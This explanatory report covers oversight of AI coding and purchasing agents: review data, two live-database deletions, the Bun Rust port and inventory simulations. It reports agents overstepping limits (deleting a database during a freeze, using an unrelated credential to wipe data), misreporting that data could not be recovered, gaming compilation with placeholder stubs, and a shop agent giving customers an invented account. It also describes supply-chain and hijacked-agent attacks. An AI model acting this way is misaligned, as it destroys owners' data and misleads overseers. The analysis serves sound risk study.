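| Request | Which bug to fix | Take the next bug from the backlog |
| Edit and test | How to fix it, and which tests would prove the fix | Write both the fix and its tests |
| Pull request | Whether the work is ready for others to see | Open the request and describe the change |
| Review | Whether the change is correct and wise | Comment on or approve another agent's change |
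| Merge | Whether the change joins the main code | Merge once the automatic checks pass |
| Deployment | When customers get it | Release it |

Many teams automated deployment before they used agents, so merging a change also releases it. On these teams, the reviewer is the last person who can stop a change. If an AI replaces that reviewer and the harness merges whatever the AI approves, the fix for a reported bug can go live without any person having read it.

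These steps apply only to changes in code. If an agent connects to the live database and deletes a table, there is no pull request to review. Some changes involve both code and data, such as a script that merges duplicate customer accounts. A colleague can review the script before it runs, but restoring the old code afterwards will not separate the accounts.

### Twice the pull requests, with thinner review

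In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
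|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for company-wide changes, their main estimate was a factor of 1.46. Developers also chose when to start using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

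For every 100 pull requests the company had handled at baseline, it now handled about 310, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times the baseline. People had commented on roughly 39 of the original 100 and now commented on about 65 of the 310, so they did more substantive reviewing in total. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

AI-written changes did not get an easier review than other changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. The AI-labelled requests received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a decision. That time includes waiting, so it does not measure how long anyone spent reading. The decline in review affected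 all the company's code, including the code people still wrote.

Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted its results by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors caused it. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found far less review in the open-source projects it studied, where 79 percent of merged pull requests written with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

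### What a flat revert rate can hide

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. If weaker review had let many more bad changes through, reverts should have become more common. He et al. reasonably treat the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not establish that review remained effective.

Developers can revert a fault only after they notice it, and a team that reads less of its code may notice fewer faults. The study estimates that AI use multiplied reverts per developer by 1.4 and all pull requests by 1.8, so developers were undoing more changes even though the share of pull requests reverted fell. The revert figures do not show whether AI wrote the changes that were undone.

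A team may also repair a bad change with a new one instead of reverting it. To look for this, the researchers counted how often a change's author opened a bug fix in the same code repository within a week. Bug fixes followed AI-written changes 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes, but new features also followed them 4.8 points more often, so people who submitted AI-written changes seem to have been busier in general. The check missed repairs by other people, and even its longer version covered only two weeks.

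Even a perfect count of reverts would not establish the cause. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many reverts. The company could find out by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many each kind of reviewer stopped.

Security flaws are especially easy to miss with these measures, because insecure software works normally until an attacker exploits it. People write insecure code too, so counting the flaws in agents' code doesn't show whether agents do worse. A good study would compare agents' changes with changes of the same kind and size that the same developers wrote without AI, and the inspector would not know which were which.

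The amount of code matters as well as its flaw rate. Lines changed per developer at the company rose from 5,246 to 12,505 a month. Even if AI-written code had no more flaws per line than human code, each developer would still add 2.4 times as many flaws a month, and a smaller share of the code would get a careful human review.

Studies disagree about whether AI coding tools do slower kinds of damage. A paper by He and colleagues cites two findings. In an earlier study with the same lead author, the coding tool Cursor made open-source projects more complex over time. In a controlled experiment, developers who later worked on AI-assisted code found it no harder to maintain.

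### Two deleted databases

The best-known disasters with coding agents came from actions the agents took on live systems, not from bad pull requests. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

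The agent had been doing development work but had access to the live data, and the freeze was evidently an instruction that the database did not enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases and a mode in which the agent could only plan.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Lemkin later wrote, in a post quoted by LatestLY, that Replit's rollback had worked after all. Masad said that Replit kept backups customers could restore with one click, according to NDTV. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. After an agent has caused damage, checking the backup system directly is safer than asking the agent what is left.

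The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the second case to 24 April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system.

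The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a credential that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the credential to manage web domains, but Railway's credentials were not limited to particular tasks, so this one could also delete live data. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume.

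The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his account before he knew whether the rest could be recovered. Railway restored the data a few days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Particle News, a news aggregator, says the data came from off-site disaster backups. If so, the data had been safe all along, but Railway still could not tell Crane that 30 hours after the deletion.

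Railway does not seem to dispute the central fact. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, includes the same deletion command that Crane published. Crane blamed Railway and Cursor more than the model. Tom's Hardware noted that Cursor and Anthropic had not made comparable statements.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. The command and the location of the backups are better evidence because other people could check them.

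Code review could not have prevented either deletion, because neither agent proposed a change for anyone to review. Watching the agent would hardly have helped PocketOS, since the deletion took nine seconds and most people can't understand a command and stop it that quickly. A credential that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion, and separate backups or a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to repair.

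These controls all predate AI agents, and a careless contractor with the same credential could have done the same damage. But a contractor with a login problem in a test system would probably have asked for help before trying a credential from an unrelated file. Agents make old weaknesses in access control more dangerous because they can find and exploit them within seconds.

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules. Crane now regards those rules as only advice, and enforcement as the job of the connected systems. He wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that the agent cannot complete on its own, such as a text message to a person. Having the user type "DELETE" would not be enough, since an agent can type it too.

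### Packages that nobody chose

Most programs depend on code that their owners did not write. A developer who needs to handle currencies will usually install a package, which is software that somebody has published for others to use. That package may depend on several more, which have dependencies of their own. These packages and the tools that build and deliver them make up the program's software supply chain.

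Installing a package means trusting its maintainers and everyone whose code they use. Suppose the agent fixing the sales tax bug decides that a currency package is the simplest solution. It has to choose one, pick a version and get the name exactly right. The pull request may show this as one new line in a list of dependencies, followed by hundreds of lines of automatically generated version records that few reviewers will read. A reviewer who checks the tax calculation can approve the new package without noticing it.

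The review may also come too late to stop a malicious package. Some packages run a script when installed, and the agent has to install the package before it can test its fix. A malicious script could therefore read any credentials the agent can access before anyone reviews the pull request. At PocketOS, that could have included the credential used to delete the database.

Attackers can also influence which package an agent installs. They can publish a package whose name differs by one letter from a popular one, or praise their own package on a web page the agent is likely to read. Language models also sometimes make things up, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents invented tools that did not exist. An agent that invents a package name usually gets an error when it tries to install the package, but if an attacker has registered that name, the agent installs the attacker's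 package.

People often install packages carelessly too, and few developers read all the code they use. Agents differ mostly in that they can choose packages more often and without anyone knowing a choice was made. A firm can regain some control by letting agents install only approved packages at fixed versions, and by running the installation in an environment with no valuable credentials. A developer then has to approve each new package once, instead of checking every pull request for new packages.

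A package can change after it has been approved. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In June 2026, Anthropic began shipping Claude Code with a version of Bun that agents had rewritten in another programming language. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 of the new source files in his own copy of Claude Code. Anyone who installed the update was relying on about a million lines of new code that agents had written in less than two weeks under one engineer's supervision.

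### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Bun's creator supervised copies of Claude as they converted Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to convert the code by hand, but the copies of Claude did it in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

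He first spent three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. At the busiest point, about 64 copies worked at once and produced 1,300 lines a minute.

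The finished pull request added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, or a year of full-time work. To finish in 11 days without sleeping, Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute.

He read a lot of the code alongside the original, but mostly he reviewed the process that produced it. He read the translation guide, watched the agents' output and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting each case. For example, some agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, then wrote long comments justifying this. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within hours.

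Instructions were not always enough. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that interfered with each other's work, so Sumner told them not to use those commands. But some of Bun's tests deliberately use up every network connection a computer allows or start about 10,000 processes. For those tests, he wrote that he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". He set limits through the operating system, but the machine still crashed several times.

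Bun's existing tests replaced much of the reading of the code. They were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and the Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he says nobody skipped or deleted any. He also confirmed that the tests were actually running.

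These tests were unusually good for judging agents' work because they came from the original project and described behaviour that already existed. An agent that writes both a new feature and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Bun's AI reviewers lacked this independence because they ran on the same model as the translators and might have shared its blind spots.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before broke. In one, a line that looked almost the same in both languages ran in Zig, but the Rust release build left it out. Reading the two versions side by side might not have exposed this, because the fault lay in how the languages treat similar code.

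In another regression, an agent set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. A comment beside the number marked it as a placeholder, but neither the AI reviewers nor 1.4 million checks caught the error. A person who read that line might well have caught it, but someone who read a random 5 percent of the port could expect to come across only about one of the 19 faults. Reading samples is a good way to find mistakes that agents make repeatedly, but it is likely to miss most isolated ones.

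Sumner says the team fixed all 19, and that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. This comparison favours the port, although some of the improvement comes from Rust and from work done after the merge. The team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began feeding Bun's parsers (the parts that interpret code and data files) random input around the clock. That testing led to about 15 more fixes, which people reviewed.

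The team could keep looking for faults after the merge because merging the code did not release it. In early July, the Rust version was still available to the public only as a test release, and users who had trouble with it could return to the last Zig version. Going back would not undo damage to their own data, but Bun has no central database of customer records that a bad release could wipe out. PocketOS had no such protection when its agent deleted the live volume.

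The port also preserved the team's understanding of its own software. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who supervise coding agents become mentally distant from the code they must review. Sumner reduced this risk by having the agents keep the original structure, so engineers who knew the Zig code could follow the Rust. Engineers would not have this familiarity with a program that agents designed from scratch, even if it passed all its tests.

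According to Anthropic, its developers used similar methods to move ten code packages to new languages or systems within a month. Such projects suit agents because the old program shows what the new one should do. Fixing the sales tax bug is a much smaller job, but the old program gives the wrong answer, so it can't be the standard. Someone who knows the tax rules has to work out what a few sample customers should pay and check that the tests expect those amounts.

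## Agents that handle supply-chain data and purchasing

A purchasing agent's mistake usually looks like ordinary business activity, whereas a coding agent's mistake often makes a test fail or a program crash. In this section, "supply chain" means the movement of goods from maker to customer and the records used to manage it: stock levels, forecasts, supplier details, orders and invoices.

### Recommending an order and placing it

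In most firms, a formula recommends how much to order and a planner makes the final decision, according to Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. Firms have mostly added language models to this process without replacing the planner. Most uses so far cover one narrow task, such as forecasting demand, according to Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. Agustin Huerta of the technology company Globant says in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026) that few organisations give agents much freedom, and that agents typically read records and then write a summary or a draft.

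It is becoming easier for agents to carry out purchases. IT Brew reports that Mastercard, Visa and Google already let agents buy things for users. It is hard to find detailed public accounts of large companies whose agents buy inventory on their own, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and one small shop.

The line between recommending a purchase and making one is also not always clear. Many firms have software that reorders automatically when recorded stock runs low. At these firms, an agent that can only edit the stock record can cause a purchase without having permission to buy anything.

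### Forty cases recorded as forty bottles

Suppose a firm that sells bottled sauce has run out and orders 40 cases of 24 bottles. All 40 cases arrive. An agent reads "40" on the delivery note and enters 40 in the stock system, which counts single bottles, so the system shows 40 bottles when the firm has 960.

No software rejects the entry, because 40 is a valid amount of stock. The firm also has no test that defines the right answer, as it might for a tax calculation, and every later system then uses the 40 as if it were correct.

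The firm's software tops stock up to 960 bottles whenever it falls below 240. It calculates that the firm needs another 920 and orders 39 cases, or 936 bottles, for £936, although the firm needs none. If the agent misreads the next delivery in the same way, the record will rise by only 39 and the software will order again.

The supplier sends a correct invoice for 40 cases, £960. If the payment software compares only the numbers, the order, receipt and invoice all show 40, and it pays. Because the payment is right, nobody has a reason to check the stock record. If the software converts everything to bottles, the order and invoice show 960 but the receipt shows 40, so it holds the payment. An agent that settled this mismatch by trusting the receipt would pay £40 and leave the supplier £920 short.

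Customers normally buy 240 bottles a week through the firm's website. This week the website stops selling after 40 because the stock record has reached zero. The next forecast, which averages the last four weeks, drops from 240 to 190. The firm has bought twice the stock it needed and now expects to sell less of it. Correcting the stock count won't repair the forecast, because the 40-bottle week stays in the sales history.

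| Point | Check that would catch the error |
|---|---|
| Receipt | Require a unit with every quantity, convert it to bottles and compare it with the order |
| Reorder | Hold any order for a product that has just had a full delivery |
| Payment | Match the order, receipt and invoice in bottles |
| Forecast | Leave out days when the product showed as sold out, and count the shelf if a popular product suddenly shows zero |

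The check at receipt takes the least work, and it prevents all the later errors. A limit of £1,000 per order would not have stopped the £936 reorder. Human approval might not have either, since the buyer would see low stock and an order of the usual size. To catch the error, she would need to see the recent delivery on the same screen.

People confuse cases and units too, but a warehouse clerk can see the 40 large boxes when he types the number, while the agent has only the delivery note. An agent that handles every delivery could also repeat the mistake on every product that comes in cases.

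### How small changes grow

The supplier receives a second large order soon after the first and may conclude that the sauce has become popular. If it raises its own orders, the firm's mistake spreads up the supply chain. Even when nobody makes a mistake, small changes in demand can grow as orders pass from customers towards the factory, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

Suppose a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor each keep two weeks' stock, and customers have been buying 100 bottles a week. One week they buy 110. The retailer orders 130, which replaces the 110 and adds 20 because two weeks' stock is now 220 instead of 200. The wholesaler follows the same rule, replacing 130 and adding 60, and orders 190. The distributor replaces 190, adds 180 and orders 370. A 10 percent rise in sales has become a 270 percent rise in the orders that reach the factory.

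If customers keep buying 110, the retailer orders 110 the next week. The wholesaler sees a fall from 130, cuts its stock and orders only 70, and the distributor orders nothing. Each firm followed a sensible rule using the only information it had. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) notes that this effect raises inventory costs and worsens service along the chain.

### Language models in the beer game

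Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer distribution game, which dates from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order. Only the retailer knows what customers are buying, and shipments typically take two weeks to arrive. Players pay for stock they hold and for orders they cannot fill.

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to language models and repeated a 25-week game 30 times with identical demand and instructions.

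| Model | Average cost | Cost of worst run | Variation (standard deviation as a share of the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The comparison group was more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Without special help, GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33 percent lower than the student teams did, and Qwen's were 77 percent lower. With better instructions, shared data and a budget, the best setup's costs were 80 percent lower. Students are not professional buyers, but the paper cites earlier research in which the two groups performed similarly.

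The average student cost, calculated from the paper's percentages, is about 5,900 or 6,900, depending on which model's results are used. On either figure, GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than the student average, while Qwen's worst run cost less than half that average. Variation between runs is therefore a good reason to distrust GPT-5 mini but a weak reason to prefer students to Qwen.

Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for variation between identical runs that increases up the supply chain and over time. In most weeks the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the factory's differed greatly. The differences persisted when customers bought exactly four units every week, so changes in demand could not have caused them. An agent that orders slightly too much in week 3 has different stock in week 5, and its supplier must interpret a different order.

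Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers for each decision did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a sound ordering policy. For example, they overreact to unfilled orders and fail to account for goods already on the way. Voting does not correct these faults when the answers share them.

Training one model on all four positions together worked much better, but training a separate model for each position on its own costs made the chain perform worse than it did with no training at all. Real suppliers are separate companies that seldom share their costs, so joint training may be hard to copy.

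A budget is easier to introduce. In one comparison it cut Qwen's average cost by 22 percent and the cost of its worst run by 45 percent, although elsewhere in the paper the average saving for Qwen is given as 3 percent. The researchers set the budget at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance, whereas a real firm would have to estimate demand. According to the paper, a limit set too low would stop an agent from responding to a real surge in demand.

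Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, also found a bullwhip effect among DeepSeek and GPT agents. The variance of orders rose by 74 to 82 percent along the chain, even though demand followed a stable, known pattern. The average variance was far lower than in two human studies, but the medians were much closer, at between 12 and 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for people. A few human teams with extremely variable orders account for most of the difference in the averages.

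A simple formula that tracked recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect in the same simulation. Jiang and colleagues consider this a weakness because they want software that imitates people, but a firm that wants steady orders would see it as an advantage.

### Formulas, models and people

Formulas have a different weakness in that they account only for what somebody has built into them. Baek and colleagues compared a standard formula with language models on 1,320 inventory problems, including some with sudden changes in demand and orders that never arrived. On a profit measure where higher is better, the formula scored 0.445 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494. Gemini did best, at 0.538, when it received the formula's recommendation and could overrule it. Language models were better at detecting real changes, such as seasonal demand for swimwear, but sometimes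 mistook random variation for a trend.

In a classroom, 69 people then worked through three of these problems. When people read the AI's recommendation and decided each order themselves, they scored 0.534. When the AI placed the orders and people could only give it guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, slightly below the 0.482 the AI scored alone. People helped most by stepping in when the AI had misjudged the situation, for instance when it had not recognised that an order was lost.

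This supports keeping a person in the loop for important orders. But each participant managed only one product at a time, so it does not show that a person could do the same for 10,000 products.

A firm could instead have a language model write the ordering rule once and let ordinary software apply it. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes a rule that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote:

order = min(cap, max(0, T − m − γ√v))

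T is the target stock, m is the stock the firm expects to have left, v is the variance of that estimate, and γ sets how uncertainty changes the order. The fitted value of γ was negative in every setting, so the firm orders more when its future stock is less certain. With a target of 1,000 bottles, 700 expected, a variance of 2,500 and γ at −1, the order is 1,000 − 700 + 50 = 350 bottles. A cap of 300 would reduce the order to 300.

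Such a rule gives the same order whenever it gets the same figures, and the firm can test it on years of past sales before relying on it. It would still overorder if someone recorded 960 bottles as 40, but no single order could exceed the cap.

### A shop run by Claude

Simulated businesses lack complications such as wrong invoices from suppliers and customers asking for discounts. Some of these arose in 2025 at a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where a Claude model decided what to stock, when to restock and what to charge. The AI safety company Andon Labs acted as the shop's wholesaler.

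Anthropic reported that a shop run by an AI agent took its biggest loss when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. Each purchase and sale was a valid transaction, so only someone who compared the two prices could see the mistake. For a while, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

The agent's order limit was only advice written in its instructions, like the safety rules PocketOS gave its own agent. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the instructions said that the shop could hold about 30 of each product and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this."

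Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of a shop run by an AI agent, in which newer models and better tools were introduced and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic still gave the agent no way to pay, so it had to consult a person before every purchase. The shop is therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform if they bought without approval.

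### The compromised purchasing agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that can approve payments by itself, so an attacker who takes over one of its minor tools can approve payments under the agent's trusted identity. The attacker can also alter contracts, and other agents have come to rely on whatever the purchasing agent sends them.

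An attacker who can alter contracts can also defeat the checks that rely on them. Suppose a supplier's contract sets a price of £1 a bottle and the attacker sends an invoice at £3. A clerk or program that compares the two will stop the payment. If the attacker first changes the contract price to £3, the invoice will pass the same check.

A brief search turned up no real case of this kind, although a victim might not have recognised one or made it public. *The hidden risk of AI autonomy* (Reavis, 2026) describes a similar attack, in which someone gets a purchasing agent to approve a huge payment, but it is also hypothetical. Payment fraud against people, however, is common. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags* cites a survey in which 76 percent of US organisations had faced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2025. Criminals clearly have the motive, and agents that can make payments would give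 them another way to commit fraud.

### Older controls on new buyers

Finance departments long ago developed controls for buyers who make mistakes or steal. These controls were under strain before agents arrived. In *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a survey of 150 US executives that PYMNTS Intelligence produced with the payments company Bottomline, only 12 percent strongly agreed that their approval controls kept up with the speed and volume of payments.

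Spending limits carry over to agents almost unchanged if the payment system enforces them. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* (2026), Donald Kossmann of the fintech company Chargebacks911 also recommends restricting which suppliers and categories an agent can buy from, and setting an expiry date on its authority. He warns against assuming that an authorised purchase is one the user wanted; the 39 cases of sauce were fully authorised but unwanted.

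Three-way matching compares the order, the receipt and the invoice before the firm pays. It works because the buyer, the warehouse and the supplier normally each create one of these records. A firm can safely let an agent or a simple program do the comparing. But if the agent that placed the order also writes the receipt by copying the invoice, the three records will agree even if no goods arrived. The firm can prevent this by having warehouse staff count or scan the goods without seeing the invoice.

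Matching an invoice to an order also does not establish who will get the money. PYMNTS's *What the Treasury and SEC Can Teach CFOs About Fraud* (2026) gives an example in which a convincing email asks a firm to change a supplier's bank details, and the invoice matches a real order. The defence is to confirm the change through a contact the firm already trusts rather than one given in the email. An agent that reads email should therefore not be able to edit bank details.

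A check on the recipient can be fast and automatic. The US Treasury screened more than 1.1 billion federal payments in fiscal 2026 and stopped about 13,500 that would have gone to ineligible people, many of them dead. A tired reviewer would be unlikely to find these payments, since they made up roughly one in 80,000.

Purchasing agents weaken separation of duties more than any other control. Separation of duties prevents any one person from, for example, adding a supplier, ordering from it and approving its invoice, so a thief needs an accomplice and a second person has a chance to catch mistakes. If one agent does all three jobs, the control no longer exists, even if the software still displays three approval steps.

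Giving the jobs to separate agents with separate logins restores part of the control, but it does not guarantee independent review. In the second phase of its shop, Anthropic had a second agent, acting as chief executive, approve financial decisions. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

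The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The onion contract suggests that agents built on the same model are a poor choice for approving even the moderate-stakes decisions. Yang's results on automated checkers suggest that pairing an agent with a set of fixed rules would work better.

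In a very small firm, an agent can add some separation of duties. An owner who orders, receives and pays for everything herself has no second check. If an agent takes over the ordering while she still counts the deliveries and pays the bills, both she and the agent have to make a mistake before she pays for goods that never came.

She could still pay for goods she does not need. The second order of sauce would pass all three controls because it was under the spending limit, the supplier delivered and billed exactly what the software had ordered, and a different party could have handled each step. To stop it, somebody or something has to compare the stock record with the shelf before the order goes out.

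## Whether deployment is outrunning oversight

The sauce firm let an agent edit its stock records before anyone added a check on units. The practitioners' fourth premise is that organisations usually work in this order, giving agents consequential authority faster than they close the oversight gaps. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, many of them from companies that sell security products.

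### Four rates

People who say that deployment is outrunning oversight may be thinking of how many firms use agents, how much authority the agents hold, how fast their abilities are growing, or how fast controls are improving. The premise itself compares authority with controls. Suppose a firm's agents take A consequential actions a month, and a share c of these are of a kind where some person or control would catch a harmful one in time. Then:

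uncovered actions = A × (1 − c)

Deployment is outrunning oversight at a firm if the number of consequential agent actions its controls don't cover is growing. If its agents take 1,000 such actions a month and its controls cover half of them, 500 are uncovered. If the agents' actions double to 2,000, coverage has to rise to 75 percent just to keep the uncovered number at 500. At 60 percent coverage, 800 would be uncovered, so a firm can improve its controls and still fall behind. A survey of only adoption or only controls therefore can't show whether deployment is outrunning oversight.

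Researchers have measured agents' abilities better than anything else on the list. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By May 2026, METR had reported an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

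Anthropic says that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, users are more cautious than the idea that deployment is outrunning oversight implies. But the comparison behind Anthropic's claim is shaky. It sets the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code, which lasted well under five hours, against METR's five-hour figure. That figure is the time a person would need to do the work, and an agent might do the same work in 20 minutes.

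Agents' authority is much harder to measure. The password company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering professionals at large US firms in mid-2026. Kiteworks reports in *AI Agents Now Touch Twice the Data Anyone Approved* that 46 percent said they ran agents in production, and 71 percent said the agents could routinely reach sensitive information. Forty percent of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended. The survey also found that agents accessed, on average, twice as much data as anyone had approved, although it is hard to see how respondents could have estimated this accurately.

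These figures suggest that many firms ignore least privilege. But they cover a single point in time, so they don't show whether agents' access is growing, and they are mostly about reading data. Whether deployment is outrunning oversight depends more on how many agents can pay suppliers, delete records or deploy code, and nobody seems to have tracked that from year to year.

### Where the adoption figures come from

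The best evidence of rapid adoption is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Among respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents, meaning it had gone beyond experiments and pilots. A year earlier the figure was 27 percent. This group had 595 respondents, so the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. If the earlier sample was of similar size, chance probably doesn't explain the 13-point rise.

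McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in making adoption look widespread. Its sample also overrepresents big companies. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 36 percent of the 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, though such organisations make up a far smaller share of all businesses. McKinsey found that smaller companies were much slower to scale up their use of AI.

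The figure most often compared with adoption rates comes from Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access. Its *AI at Work 2025* (2025) reported that 91 percent of organisations used AI agents but only 10 percent had a well-developed strategy for managing "non-human identities". That term covers every device, application and automated process with its own login, so a firm could have a good plan for its agents and still answer no because it had neglected its old service accounts. In the same survey, 36 percent had a centralised governance model for AI.

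Okta's contractor also telephoned candidates beforehand and sent the survey only to those with relevant experience. That is a sensible way to get informed answers, but it probably excluded executives whose firms did little with AI, so the 91 percent figure is a poor estimate for businesses in general.

The 10 percent figure has since been interpreted more broadly. SecurityBrief UK, covering later Okta research, wrote that 90 percent of organisations had no comprehensive strategy for governing autonomous agents, though it added that most firms using agents were still in early or limited deployment. Okta's *Businesses at Work Report 2026* repeats the 10 percent, although the company had by then asked a different group of executives about their AI strategy. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, based on a survey that March, reports that 53 percent had an established strategy for AI deployment. That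 survey also asked a different question, so the rise from 10 to 53 percent does not necessarily mean that governance improved fivefold in a year.

Two other common figures are harder to trace. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* cites Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026* for the finding that 29 percent of organisations were prepared to secure the agents they planned to deploy, but gives no sample size or survey wording. The figure may come from Cisco's annual survey of 8,000 senior IT and business leaders at organisations with more than 500 employees, but that is a guess. The briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group behind a security standard for agents, reports that 21 percent of executives had complete visibility into what agents could access and do. Help Net Security does not name the survey behind that figure.

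| Figure | Who answered | What it measures | Business of the sponsor or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% scaling agents, up from 27% (McKinsey) | 595 people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Use beyond pilots | Consulting |
| 91% using agents (Okta) | 260 executives screened for relevant experience | Any current use | Identity security |
| 10% with a strategy (Okta) | The same 260 executives | A well-developed plan for all non-human identities | Identity security |
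| 29% prepared (Help Net Security, from Cisco) | Not stated | Respondents' own view of their readiness | Networking and security |
| 21% with complete visibility (Help Net Security, from the AIUC-1 briefing) | Executives, number not stated | Knowledge of agents' permissions, tools or data access | A security standard for agents |

Subtracting one row from another, as in "91 percent have agents but only 10 percent govern them", is therefore a mistake even when both figures come from the same survey.

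### How the question changes the answer

Survey results on visibility depend heavily on wording. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 68 percent of organisations claimed high visibility into their agents. According to Çıtak (2026), a survey of 235 senior security leaders by Cybersecurity Insiders and the identity-security company Saviynt found that 92 percent lacked full visibility into their AI identities.

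| Survey | Wording | Share who said they had it |
|---|---|---|
| Okta, 2026 | Confident in visibility into AI tools | 90% |
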